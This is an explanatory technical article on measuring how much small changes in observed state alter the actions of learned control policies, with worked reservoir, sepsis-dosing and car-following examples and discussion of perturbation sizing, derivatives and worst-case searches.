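# Input sensitivity of learned control policies: how small changes in the observed state change the recommended action

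## What does it mean for a control policy to be sensitive to its inputs?

A control policy is a rule that takes a description of the current situation and returns an action. A water authority can use one to decide how much water to release from a reservoir, an intensive-care unit to propose a drug dose, and a car to set its throttle and brakes based on the gap to the vehicle ahead. Engineers long wrote these rules by hand, but reinforcement learning now produces many of them. In this family of methods, an algorithm adjusts the rule step by step to increase the reward it collects, using either trials in a simulator or records of past decisions.

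Input sensitivity is how much the recommended action changes when the observed state changes slightly. A useful policy needs some sensitivity, since a dam has to release more as the water rises. If the policy is too sensitive, a gauge that reads half a per cent high can lead it to recommend a large release instead of a small one.

### The basic terms

The *state* is the set of numbers the policy receives at one moment, and each number is a *feature*. The *action* is what the policy recommends in that state. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish.

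*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) provides an example. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's faulty response to an infection. For each interval of a patient's stay, the hospital record supplies 38 features, of which 33 vary over time, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and 5 stay fixed. The action is one of 25 combinations of five levels of intravenous fluid and five levels of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The reward is 100 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise, so the return in effect measures survival.

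The patient's true condition is not on that list, because nobody can observe it directly. Sun and Tang infer a compact summary of it from the measurements so far, and their policy acts on that summary. For input sensitivity, "state" means the numbers the policy receives, not the patient or lake being measured. Two gauges on the same lake can report slightly different storages on the same morning, and a policy can recommend a different action for each reading.

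A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability to each possible action. With a stochastic policy, an analyst has to choose what to compare between inputs, and the mean action is a common choice. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the mean action to evaluate robot controllers, so that random draws inside the policy are not mistaken for responses to the input.

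Write π(s) for the action that the policy π recommends in state s, and δ for a *perturbation*, a small change to one or more features. The input sensitivity at s is then

S(s) = |π(s + δ) − π(s)|

A policy's sensitivity is measured by giving it a state and a slightly altered version of that state, then taking the size of the difference between the two recommended actions. The policy stays fixed, and so does the world, since neither action has to be carried out. The natural way to judge whether a change is small is to compare it with how much the feature varies on its own. One degree is a large change in body temperature but a trivial one in the weather.

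When the action has several components, such as the torques at a robot's joints, the change in action has to be summarized as a single number. *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026) uses the largest change in any component, which it calls action sensitivity. The experimenters took 252 states saved from a simulated humanoid's completed walks and called the policy again with six altered inputs at each one. These 1,512 extra calls did not change the walks. The alterations were drastic, and one set all 82 numbers describing the body and its commands to zero. That tests how heavily a policy relies on a whole stream of input, rather than how it reacts to a small error in one number.

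When the actions are discrete, as with the 25 dose combinations, a perturbation either leaves the recommendation unchanged or switches it to another action. Such a switch is a *flip*, and the *flip rate* is the share of states at which one occurs.

S(s) describes a single state, and a policy in service meets thousands, so the values need summarising. *Typical sensitivity* is the median of S(s) over the states the policy meets, with half the values below it and half above. *Tail sensitivity* is either an upper quantile, such as the 99th percentile, which 99 per cent of the values do not exceed, or the mean of the values beyond that quantile.

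The *Jacobian* is a table of partial derivatives. Each entry gives the rate at which one component of the action changes as one feature changes and the others stay fixed. The *Lipschitz constant* is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two states, either over the whole domain (the global constant) or near one point (the local constant). It measures the worst case, regardless of how often those states occur.

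### An invented reservoir

Suppose a reservoir's storage averages 1,000 million cubic metres, with a standard deviation of 200 million. Storage is roughly normally distributed, so it lies between 800 million and 1,200 million about two-thirds of the time. The variable z is storage measured in standard deviations from its mean, so a storage of 1,100 million is z = 0.5. The policy's only feature is storage, and its only action is the rate of release.

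Rule A releases 50 + 10z cubic metres per second. This equals one cubic metre per second for every 20 million cubic metres in storage, so an empty reservoir releases nothing. Rule B releases 20 cubic metres per second when storage is below 1,200 million cubic metres and 80 when it is at or above that level.

| Storage (million m³) | z | Rule A (m³/s) | Rule B (m³/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | −1 | 40 | 20 |
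| 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| 1,100 | 0.5 | 55 | 20 |
| 1,200 | 1 | 60 | 80 |
| 1,400 | 2 | 70 | 80 |

Neither rule moves the gates. An operator reads the recommended release off a screen, decides whether it makes sense, and opens them by hand.

### Where the concern came from

Rule B is a form of on-off control, which simple thermostats use. Rule A is a form of proportional control, in which the action is proportional to the error (the distance between where the system is and where it should be). In the textbook *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2008) explain that on-off control often makes a system oscillate because a small change in the error drives the actuator across its full range. Proportional control avoids this by multiplying the error by a fixed number, the gain, until the actuator reaches its limits.

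The gain is the oldest measure of input sensitivity, and choosing it involves a trade-off that also applies to learned policies. A high gain corrects errors quickly but also amplifies inaccuracies in the sensor readings. MIT's *Noise Performance* (2024), a lecture from a course on control design, illustrates this with an arm lifted by a propeller. As the gains increase, the arm settles sooner, but the same sensor noise makes its motion noisier.

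Neural networks raised a second concern. A network can have millions of parameters and no single gain to inspect, and by the mid-2010s researchers knew that imperceptible changes to a picture could change an image classifier's output. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, tested for the same weakness in policies that play Atari video games from the screen image. They used the network's gradients to compute the direction in which a tiny change to every pixel would do the most harm, rather than adding random noise. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, changes of 0.001 per pixel cut the game score by half or more in many cases.

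Robotics researchers took up the subject because of hardware failures. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) describes quadrotor drones whose learned controllers sent the motors a rapidly oscillating signal. The motors overheated, and some drones would not fly. To test whether complicated flight dynamics were the cause, the team built a toy problem without them, in which the policy receives the distance to a target and the best action is to move by that distance. The ideal policy is a straight line, like Rule A, but the trained policies were close to a two-valued switch, like Rule B.

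That result shows that Rule B is not a straw man, but an abrupt switch is not always a training defect. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) points out that the best policy for swinging a pendulum upright has sharp boundaries. The motor pushes clockwise on one side of a boundary and anticlockwise on the other, which is correct when measurements are perfect.

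### Neighbouring quantities

Researchers in these fields often measured something related to input sensitivity rather than input sensitivity itself. Huang and colleagues, for example, reported how far the return, or score, fell. Barbara and colleagues compared two problems. In the first, an attacker chooses a sequence of perturbations, each below some size limit, to make the return as low as possible. In the second, the attacker chooses the perturbation that most changes the action at a single moment, regardless of its effect on the return. The second problem is S(s) with the worst available δ. Attackers often solve it instead of the first because the first requires a model of how the system responds to each action.

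The size of a change in the recommended action can differ widely from its effect on return. In a *near-tie*, a state in which two different actions have almost the same expected value, a perturbation can flip the recommendation from one to the other with almost no loss of return. A simulator that scores only return would record the flip as harmless. But when a car has barely enough room to stop, braking slightly less hard can cause a crash. Return also depends on what happens afterwards, since the next action may correct a bad one. S(s) leaves out these effects, so it is a narrower measure, but it is much easier to obtain because it requires only the policy and a list of states, and the actions don't have to be tried on a real patient or dam.

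Jerkiness over time is easier still to mistake for input sensitivity, because a sensitive policy with a noisy sensor does produce jerky actions. Ahn and colleagues separate the two with a short piece of calculus. Let J be the Jacobian of the policy and suppose that the sensor reports the true state s plus some noise ε. The rate at which the action a changes is then

da/dt = J · ds/dt + J · dε/dt

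The first term comes from real changes in the state and the second from noise. A log of actions records only their sum. If a wet week lifts the reservoir from 1,000 to 1,400 million cubic metres, Rule A raises the release from 50 to 70, which is not a flaw in the rule. If a lake stays level and its gauge has little noise, even a very sensitive policy keeps giving the same recommendation.

Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, attribute the oscillation of learned robot controllers to policies that react too strongly to minor changes of state. The equation partly supports this, since J multiplies both terms. But a record of steady actions is weak evidence of low sensitivity, because it covers only the directions in which the state happened to move. In ordinary traffic, the gap to the car ahead and that car's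 speed tend to change together, so a month of smooth driving may reveal very little about how the policy would respond if the gap reading shifted by a metre and the speed reading did not. Robotics papers distinguish *temporal* smoothness, which is smoothness along the path the system takes, from *spatial* smoothness, which is smoothness in every direction around a state and means the same thing as low input sensitivity.

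A policy can also be too insensitive to its inputs. A rule that released 50 cubic metres per second at every storage would have an input sensitivity of zero, but would be useless in a flood. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (2026) measures how well robot policies hold still under small disturbances and whether they change their actions enough when the state really changes, and treats these as competing goals.

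"Sensitivity" also has an older use in statistics, where a sensitivity analysis measures how much a result depends on the analyst's choices. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, did this for sepsis treatment with the records of 7,956 intensive-care patients. They trained a baseline policy and then retrained it, changing one reasonable choice at a time: the length of the time step, the definition of the reward, the type of network that summarises the patient's history, whether that history includes past treatment, and the random seed used for training.

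Lu and colleagues found that lengthening the time step from one hour to four made the policy recommend a vasopressor 40 per cent more often. When they left past treatment out of the state, the policy recommended one at every time point for every patient. Different random seeds led to policies with similar estimated value but visibly different patterns of recommended doses, so the estimates gave no reason to prefer one policy over another. The comparison used how often each policy chose each of the 25 dose combinations across all patients. These totals can understate disagreement, because two policies with identical totals may still recommend different doses for the same patient.

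Sun and Tang later examined the effect of the time step by training policies at steps of one, two, four and eight hours, using an otherwise identical procedure. The one-hour and two-hour policies did best overall in one of their two training set-ups, but the pattern across step sizes differed in the other.

All of these comparisons give the same patient to two separately trained policies, whereas a test of input sensitivity takes one trained policy and changes the patient's numbers. Suppose Rule B came from one training run, and a second run with another seed put its threshold at 1,150 million cubic metres instead of 1,200. At a storage of 1,170, the recommendation would jump from 20 to 80 even though the storage reading was the same. The two kinds of sensitivity can still share a cause. When two doses have nearly the same estimated value, either a new seed or a slightly different blood-pressure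 reading may change which one the policy recommends.

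## How large should a small change in a feature be?

To test a policy's input sensitivity, an analyst has to decide how much to change each feature. Adding the same amount to every feature doesn't work when the features have different units. A rise of 1 is large for a body temperature in degrees Celsius but negligible for a systolic blood pressure of 120 millimetres of mercury. Even for a single feature, the size of a step depends on the unit. The reservoir's average storage is 1,000 million cubic metres, or 1 cubic kilometre, so a step of 0.1 is negligible if the programmer chose millions of cubic metres but half a standard deviation if they chose cubic kilometres.

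Researchers still use equal steps for every feature. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) adds normally distributed noise with a single standard deviation, 0.025 or 0.05, to every feature of the state. In a second version, the noise grows as the system approaches extreme conditions. This version divides selected features by their nominal magnitudes to measure how extreme the state is, but then applies the same noise level to all of them. Equal noise is reasonable when the features already have similar spreads, but otherwise it is largest, relative to a feature's spread, for the features that vary least.

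Noise with the same standard deviation need not change observations and actions equally strongly. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about a benchmark that adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 or 0.15 to a simulated robot's observations and, separately, to its actions.

### Scaling by natural variability

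The usual remedy is to make each feature's step proportional to how much that feature varies by itself:

δᵢ = ε · σᵢ

Here σᵢ is the natural variability of feature i, and ε is a number without units that is the same for all features. (In the earlier equation for jerky actions, ε stood for sensor noise.) If ε is 0.1, storage changes by 20 million cubic metres, and a body temperature with a standard deviation of 0.8 degrees changes by 0.08 degrees. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library for comparing reinforcement learning methods under disturbances, includes a noise option that similarly multiplies each feature's reference spread by one constant.

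The idea comes from global sensitivity analysis, which studies how uncertainty in a model's inputs affects its output. Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues (2008), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer*, use a model that multiplies each of four inputs by 2 and adds the results. The derivative is 2 for every input, which suggests that all four matter equally. But the inputs have standard deviations of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and plots of the output against each input show that the last has the most influence. The correction is the sigma-normalised derivative:

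Sᵢ = (σᵢ / σ_Y) · ∂Y/∂Xᵢ

where Y is the output and σ_Y its standard deviation. The squares of this quantity for the four inputs are 0.03, 0.13, 0.30 and 0.53, which are their shares of the output's variance.

A scaled step changes the action by approximately ε·σᵢ times the derivative of the policy, so dividing the change by ε and by the action's standard deviation approximates the normalised derivative in the formula above. For Rule A, the reservoir rule that raises the release steadily with storage, the approximation is exact. The release rises by 10 cubic metres per second for each standard deviation of storage, and the standard deviation of the release is also 10 cubic metres per second, so both values are 1.

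Derivatives and finite steps give different results for Rule B, which jumps from 20 to 80 cubic metres per second at a storage of 1,200 million. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined, so an analyst who relied on derivatives would conclude that storage has no effect. A finite step that crosses the threshold reveals the jump. *Sensitivity-driven adaptive construction of reduced-space surrogates* (2018) averages the squared derivative over all likely inputs before scaling it by the variance, but the method assumes a smooth model, and for Rule B the average would still be zero. Saltelli and colleagues object more broadly that each derivative describes only the point where the analyst computed it. They prefer finite steps from many starting points.

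Changing each feature by a fixed percentage also removes the units. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) calls the corresponding measure the relative sensitivity index and notes that it does not account for how much each input varies. The size of a percentage step also depends on where the scale puts its zero. For a body temperature of 37 °C, a 1% step is 0.37 °C if the temperature is recorded in Celsius, but 0.55 °C if it is recorded in Fahrenheit.

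Setting the change as a fraction of the feature's range avoids that problem. *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods* (2024) describes the Morris method, a screening technique that divides each feature's range into p levels and changes the feature by a multiple of 1/(p − 1) of the range. With four levels, the smallest step is a third of the range. A step that size can show which inputs matter at all, but it is far too large to represent a slightly wrong reading. The range also depends entirely on the smallest and largest recorded values, so it can only widen as data accumulate.

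### Which variability counts as natural?

The right σᵢ depends on what the analyst wants to find out.

| Measure of σᵢ | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation over all operating data | Whether the policy overreacts to changes that are small compared with everything it meets |
| Interquartile range (from the 25th to the 75th percentile) | The same, when a few extreme or false records inflate the standard deviation |
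| Spread within a season or regime | Whether it overreacts to changes that are small for the time of year or the patient's condition |
| Measurement error | Whether a second reading of the same situation could lead to a different recommendation |
| Change over one decision step | Whether ordinary movement between two decisions is enough to alter the recommendation |

The standard deviation over operating data is convenient for comparing features, but it can mislead when comparing policies, because a policy influences which states occur. A rule that holds reservoir storage close to 1,000 million cubic metres produces a smaller standard deviation than a rule that lets storage vary widely. If the analyst sets each policy's step sizes from its own log, the steadier policy is tested with smaller changes. A fair comparison uses the same σᵢ for both policies, computed from one reference record.

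A single false record can inflate the standard deviation. If a clerk types 10,000 instead of 1,000 once in a year of daily storage figures, a standard deviation of 200 rises to about 510, and steps based on it become two and a half times too large. The interquartile range barely changes. Dividing it by 1.35 makes it comparable to the standard deviation of a normal distribution.

Seasons matter because they can account for most of a feature's variation. If storage has a standard deviation of 200 million cubic metres over the year but 100 million within any one month, then three-quarters of the yearly variance comes from differences between months. A step of 20 million is a tenth of a standard deviation over the year but a fifth of one within April.

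Now suppose the reservoir's gauge has a typical error of 5 million cubic metres, and storage typically changes by 12 million in a day. These steps can be compared with a tenth of the yearly standard deviation:

| Perturbation | Size (million m³) | In standard deviations | Change in Rule A's release (m³/s) | Where an upward step flips Rule B (million m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge error | 5 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 1,195 to 1,200 |
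| One-day change | 12 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 1,188 to 1,200 |
| A tenth of a standard deviation | 20 | 0.1 | 1 | 1,180 to 1,200 |

Rule A's response grows in proportion to the step. Rule B's response changes by either 60 or nothing, so a larger step changes it at more storage levels but not by a larger amount. An analyst who tests only the step of 20 million is simulating a gauge with four times the error of the real one.

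The one-step change depends on how often the policy decides. If daily changes were independent, a typical daily change of 12 million cubic metres would become 12 × √7, or about 32 million cubic metres, over a week. In practice the weekly change would be higher, because wet days tend to follow wet days. A sepsis policy that decides every eight hours also needs larger steps than one that decides every hour.

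When σᵢ is the measurement error, an ε of 1 is the natural choice. When σᵢ is the standard deviation over operating data, ε is harder to justify, and a round number such as 0.1 is only a convention. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) offers a way to calibrate it. The experimenters added random disturbances to the actions of a trained policy for a simulated cube-stacking robot and ran 50 episodes at each size. The robot succeeded in 72 per cent of episodes without disturbances, 64 per cent at a size of 0.001, 24 per cent at 0.005 and none at 0.02. No disturbance matters if the size is too small, and every state looks critical if it is too large. The experiment disturbed actions, so its numbers don't apply to errors in the observed state, but the same procedure could. It would find the size at which errors start to do harm, which may be larger or smaller than the errors a real sensor makes.

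### Features that cannot move freely

River inflow is low on most days and very high during a flood. Suppose its median is 20 cubic metres per second and its logarithm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the inflow itself is then about 43. A downward step of a tenth of that, 4.3, would make a dry-day inflow of 4 negative but hardly change a flood of 400. Taking the step on the logarithm avoids this problem, because an upward step of 0.1 raises every inflow by about 10 per cent, from 4 to 4.4 or from 400 to 442.

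A binary feature cannot change by a small amount. If one patient in ten is on a ventilator, the feature that records this as 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.3. Adding a tenth of that to 0 gives 0.03, a value no real patient can have. A neural network would still return a dose for this input, so the mistake is easy to miss. The only meaningful test is to switch the feature from 0 to 1 or back. That is usually a large change in circumstances, so the results should be kept separate from those for continuous features.

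The smallest possible change in a count is 1. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, explain a policy's action by changing one feature at a time and scoring how much the action changes. For Blackjack, they raised or lowered the player's total or the dealer's visible card by one point, or switched the feature that records whether the player holds an ace that can count as 11. Even one point is a fairly large step, since a total above 21 loses the game. Switching the ace feature can also produce an impossible hand, such as a total of 8 that includes an ace counted as 11.

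Physical limits sometimes force a smaller step. If the reservoir holds at most 1,500 million cubic metres and currently holds 1,490, an upward step of 20 has to stop at 10. A program that shortens the step without recording the change will understate the policy's sensitivity when the reservoir is nearly full, which is when a wrong release could do the most damage. The analyst can either record the actual step or test only the downward step there. Tests of sensor faults are exempt from these limits because a broken gauge can report more water than the reservoir can hold, and the policy will receive that reading.

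Other features are calculated from each other. If a policy receives both storage and percentage full, raising one without the other describes a reservoir that cannot exist. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a car that must stop at an obstacle. The state includes the distance travelled and the distance left, which always add up to the same total. The policy accelerates as hard as possible and then brakes as hard as possible, using only the distance left to decide when to switch. Changing the distance travelled alone therefore does not change the action. When Wang and colleagues adjusted the distance left to match, both features received the same high score around the moment of braking.

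The method learns the links between features from logged data, but it needs a diagram of which features affect which. When a link is simple arithmetic, it is easier to change the raw measurement and recalculate every feature that depends on it.

### Features that move together

Correlated features are harder because neither one determines the other. Suppose cars on a road average 25 metres per second with a standard deviation of 5, and the gap to the car ahead averages 50 metres with a standard deviation of 10. Speed and gap are jointly normal, with a positive correlation of 0.9 because drivers leave longer gaps at higher speeds.

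Raising both the speed and the gap by one standard deviation gives a speed of 30 and a gap of 60, which is a common combination. Raising the speed and lowering the gap by one standard deviation each gives a speed of 30 and a gap of 40. Each value is ordinary by itself, but this combination is about 13,000 times rarer than the first. If an analyst picks the direction of each step at random, half the tests go against the correlation.

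Steps of a tenth of a standard deviation stay closer to normal traffic but have the same fault. When the speed rises by 0.5 metres per second, the gap should rise by 0.9 metres on average. If the test lowers the gap by 1 metre instead, it ends up 1.9 metres from its expected value. At a given speed, the gap has a standard deviation of only 4.36 metres, so the analyst has moved it by more than 0.4 standard deviations instead of the intended 0.1.

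The remedy is to draw both steps from the covariance matrix, which holds each feature's variance and the covariance of each pair. Here the variances are 25 and 100, and the covariance is 0.9 × 5 × 10 = 45. The analyst draws two independent numbers, u₁ and u₂, from a standard normal distribution and computes:

speed step = ε · 5u₁

gap step = ε · (9u₁ + 4.36u₂)

The gap step still has a standard deviation of ε × 10, but the speed step now determines most of it. With ε at 0.1, among draws that raise the speed by 0.5, fewer than 1 in 100,000 would lower the gap by 1 metre or more. With more features, a standard routine called Cholesky decomposition supplies the coefficients.

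Saltelli and colleagues advise analysts to avoid correlated samples where possible, because such samples are laborious to generate and require many more model runs. They suggest instead writing the dependence between inputs as an explicit relationship plus noise. The two equations above can be read that way, since the gap step is 1.8 times the speed step plus an independent random term.

When testing measurement error, the steps should come from the covariance of the errors rather than the covariance of the operating data, because separate instruments usually make independent errors. The radar may misjudge the gap by several metres while the speedometer is correct, and a covariance matrix from operating data would almost never produce that case. The policy will receive the resulting combinations of gap and speed even if they never occur on the road.

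### Sizes that researchers have used

Wang and colleagues report changing continuous features by 0.01 of their range and discrete ones by the smallest possible unit, but their descriptions of the collision problem and a crop irrigation problem give 0.1 instead of 0.01. If the reservoir's records ran from 300 to 1,500 million cubic metres, the two steps would be 12 million and 120 million. A change of 12 million is ordinary for one day, while 120 million is more than half a standard deviation.

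They also tested how the size of the step affects their scores. A very small step may leave the action unchanged, which gives a feature a score of zero even if the policy uses it. In Blackjack, changing the player's total by one point usually did not change the decision. In the collision problem, larger steps gave non-zero scores at more moments, because they could reach the switching point from further away. But the highest score fell, because the score is the change in action divided by the size of the step. Likewise, Rule B's jump of 60 units of release works out to 12 units per million cubic metres with a step of 5 million, but only 3 with a step of 20 million.

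In a simulated spacecraft landing, changing a feature by different amounts produced the same general pattern of scores. Wang and colleagues still warn against comparing raw scores from changes of different sizes, and suggest dividing each set of scores by its highest value first.

In *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) studied learned policies for managing computer clusters, which decide, for instance, how many copies of a program to run or which job to start next. They mainly measured performance relative to a simpler rule rather than the change in action, but their way of choosing perturbation sizes would suit either measure. Before running any perturbed tests, they recorded nine predictions and the size of each perturbation in a timestamped document. One perturbation was a ten-second delay in the measurements, a size they based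 on data from Google's cluster manager, Borg. A delay shifts each feature by however much it changed in the meantime, so correlated features move together without a covariance matrix.

Khilji and colleagues also planned in advance to repeat each test at a range of sizes and to report any verdict that reversed within the realistic range. The only verdict that reversed was for Decima, a policy that schedules jobs. Decima was far better than a fixed division of the machines at the planned delay setting of 1.0, and it was better at every other setting except 0.25, where the fixed division was better in 24 of 30 paired runs. The result at 0.25 remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

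Strangely, the learned policy lost only at a mild delay. Khilji and colleagues checked the program that generated the delays and found no rounding error. Each setting used its own random draw, so they do not treat the results as points on a smooth curve. Still, testing only 0.25 would have led to the opposite conclusion from testing only 1.0. In another of their systems, a simple threshold rule coped with delays of up to two seconds but fell behind from five seconds, so a single test at ten seconds would not have shown when it began to fall behind.

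The choice of states also affects the result. The same study tested DeepRM, a policy that allocates computing resources, with perturbations of size 0.05 computed to mislead it. These changed its preferred action 69.8 per cent of the time on one set of states and 75.2 per cent on another.

### Reporting the choice

Other researchers can repeat a sensitivity test only if they know σᵢ and the data it came from, the value of ε, and the states tested. They also need to know whether the features were changed separately or together, and how the analyst handled limits, discrete features and derived features. Testing several step sizes, chosen in advance, would show whether the ranking of policies depends on step size.

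The analyst raised and lowered the reservoir's storage at every state in ten years of daily records. The steps were 5 million cubic metres (the gauge error), 12 million (the typical daily change) and 20 million (a tenth of the standard deviation of storage over those ten years). Upward steps stopped at the reservoir's capacity of 1,500 million. For each step size at each state, the analyst kept the larger of the two changes in release, one from raising storage and one from lowering it.

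## How is the change in the recommended action measured at one state?

The reservoir test needed only three evaluations of the policy for each state and step size because storage was the only feature. For a sepsis policy with 33 changing features, the analyst can change one vital sign, all 33 features at random, or all 33 in the combination that changes the recommended dose most. These tests can give very different results for the same patient.

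### Changing one feature at a time

The simplest method changes feature i by its scaled step and leaves the others alone:

Sᵢ(s) = |π(s + εσᵢeᵢ) − π(s)|

Here eᵢ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i. With N features, the test takes N + 1 evaluations of the policy, or 2N + 1 if each feature moves both up and down, which is 67 for the 33 features. The method works on any policy, even one whose internals are secret, and it shows which feature caused each change in the action.

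Changing one feature at a time can't detect effects that need two features to change together. Suppose a car brakes hard when the gap ahead is below 40 metres and its speed is above 30 metres per second. At a gap of 40.5 and a speed of 29.8, neither shortening the gap by 1 metre nor raising the speed by 0.5 metres per second triggers hard braking, but doing both does. Partly for this reason, the textbook chapter *Sensitivity Analysis* recommends one-at-a-time tests only as a first look that takes little computation. These tests also describe only one point, but that matters less here because the aim is to measure the response at one state, and the analyst will repeat the test at many others.

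A single step can also miss a narrow band where the recommended action differs. If a policy recommends a different release only when the observed value is between 1,205 and 1,215 million cubic metres, a step from 1,200 to 1,220 million skips the band and shows no change. A sweep avoids this by moving one feature gradually across a range and recording the action at each point.

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) used sweeps to inspect a policy for the compressed-air system of a tool factory. The policy sets the compressors' output based on the air pressure, a demand forecast and the current level of each compressor. The team held the pressure at one of five values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar and raised the forecast from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor.

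With one compressor, the output changed smoothly. With three, it rose in jumps, which Bezold and colleagues interpret as the policy switching on another compressor. Some jumps are unavoidable because one of the three runs at a fixed speed and can only be on or off. The sweep covers a much wider range than a small forecast error, but the analyst can use it to choose where to test small errors.

### Derivatives and the scaled Jacobian

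A derivative is the change in action divided by the step size, as the step shrinks towards zero. Rule B's derivative is zero away from the threshold because a small enough step does not reach the threshold. At a storage of 1,195 million cubic metres, an upward step of 5 million raises the release from 20 to 80, but a step of 4 million or less leaves it at 20.

At the threshold, a downward step of any size changes the release by 60. The ratio of this change to the step size grows without bound as the step shrinks, so no derivative exists there.

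A neural network usually replaces such a jump with a steep slope. Suppose a network has learned this version of Rule B, where x is storage in millions of cubic metres:

release = 20 + 60 / (1 + exp(−(x − 1,200)/2))

Now the derivative exists everywhere. Multiplying it by 20 should predict the effect of a 20 million step, but the prediction is poor near the threshold:

| Storage (million m³) | Change predicted by the derivative (m³/s) | Actual change after a step of +20 million (m³/s) |
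|---|---|---|
| 1,180 | 0.03 | 30 |
| 1,190 | 4 | 59 |
| 1,200 | 150 | 30 |

The derivative at a state just before the steep part of the policy doesn't reflect the sharp change in action that follows. On the steep part, extrapolating from the derivative gives a change larger than the policy's whole range of actions.

Derivatives are still useful where the policy is close to a straight line over the length of the step, and they are cheap. Software for training neural networks includes automatic differentiation, which works backwards through the network and finds the derivatives of one action component with respect to every feature in a single pass. The analyst needs access to the network's internals. To make the entries of the Jacobian comparable, the analyst can scale them like the sigma-normalised derivative, but divide by the range of the action component instead of its standard deviation:

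Kᵢⱼ = (σⱼ / Rᵢ) · ∂πᵢ/∂sⱼ

Here i indexes the action components, j indexes the features, and Rᵢ is the range of component i. If Kᵢⱼ is 0.5, raising feature j by a tenth of its natural variability moves component i by about 5 per cent of its range.

Bezold and colleagues computed the derivatives at 800 random states and averaged their absolute values for each feature. Pressure ranked first in every configuration, and the first forecast value usually came second with a much lower score. They warn that these scores rank the features but don't translate into physical units.

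The ranking also depends on how the inputs were scaled. In one three-compressor configuration, the scaled pressure ran from about −0.3 to 0.3, while the forecast could approach 1. A change of one unit was therefore larger than the range of the pressure but about equal to the range of the forecast. Multiplying each derivative by the input's natural variability would correct this and would probably narrow the gap between pressure and forecast. Averaging is a separate problem, because a steep slope at 5 of the 800 states would hardly affect the mean.

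### Changing every feature at once

An invented car-following policy shows how much the choice of test matters. It sets the acceleration, in metres per second squared, to 0.1 × gap − 0.2 × speed. In the traffic described earlier, where gap and speed have a correlation of 0.9, a step of a tenth of a standard deviation is 1 metre in gap and 0.5 metres per second in speed.

| Perturbation | Change in acceleration (m/s²) |
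|---|---|
| Either feature alone, by one step | 0.10 |
| Both at random, independently | 0.14 (standard deviation) |
| Both at random, correlated as in traffic | 0.045 (standard deviation) |
| Worst combination of steps | 0.20 |

When the gap and the speed rise together, their effects on this policy largely cancel. The worst combination, a shorter gap at a higher speed, makes them add up. For normally distributed perturbations, the variance of the change in action is approximately

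ε² · J C Jᵀ

where J is the row of derivatives for that action component and C is the covariance matrix of the features or of their measurement errors. The formula is exact for this policy because it is a straight-line function of its features. For other policies, the analyst draws random perturbations, evaluates the policy at each one and looks at the distribution of the changes.

Random draws can easily miss rare responses. If 1 per cent of the possible perturbations at a state trigger a jump in the recommended action, the probability that 100 draws all miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Using 300 draws reduces this probability to about 5 per cent but takes three times as much computation at every state.

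Computing time matters most when a controller is still learning while it operates. Li and van Kampen (2025), in *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control*, designed such a controller for simulated flight. They were concerned that an overly sensitive neural network would make the aircraft oscillate. They decided against the method of Mysore and colleagues, which generates a batch of perturbed states at each step, because of the computing time. They also rejected estimating the Lipschitz constant, since it adds to the computation and does not directly describe how fast the controls move. Instead, they limited the change between successive actions, which corresponds directly to how fast an actuator can move. That change measures smoothness over time rather than input sensitivity. Someone testing a finished policy has no such time pressure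 and can usually run thousands of evaluations.

A search for the worst perturbation looks for the largest change in action that any combination of allowed steps can cause:

max |π(s + δ) − π(s)|, with |δᵢ| ≤ εσᵢ for every feature i

The limits on the features define a box around the state. If the policy is a linear function of its features, the action always changes most at a corner of the box, where each feature moves by its full step in whichever direction increases the change. This largest change is the sum of the absolute changes from moving each feature alone. If 33 features each change the action by 0.1, the worst combination changes it by 3.3. An analyst who picked corners at random would find that combination or its opposite about once in 4 billion tries.

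Derivatives make the search much faster because their signs show which way to move each feature. Huang and colleagues used these signs to find the pixel changes that misled their game-playing policies. For a curved policy, the program takes a small step, recomputes the derivatives and repeats, moving any feature that has left the box back to its edge. If the program is maximising the distance between the two actions, it must start from a slightly perturbed state, because at the original state the distance is zero, its minimum, and the derivatives give no direction.

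Any change the search finds is one the policy really makes, but a larger one may exist elsewhere in the box, and ruling that out requires a formal bound. The search also fails on Rule B because the rule's derivatives are zero on both sides of the threshold. For such policies, the program has to try many points and compare the actions directly.

### The smallest change that causes a flip

When the actions are discrete, the analyst can turn the question round and look for the nearest state with a different recommendation:

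d(s) = min distance(s, s′), over all states s′ with π(s′) ≠ π(s)

One measure is d(s), the distance from the state s to the nearest state where the recommended action is different. For Rule B at 1,100 million cubic metres, d(s) is 100 million, or half a standard deviation. At 1,190 million, it is 10 million. The analyst doesn't have to choose a step size in advance, because a perturbation smaller than d(s) can't change the action, whatever its direction.

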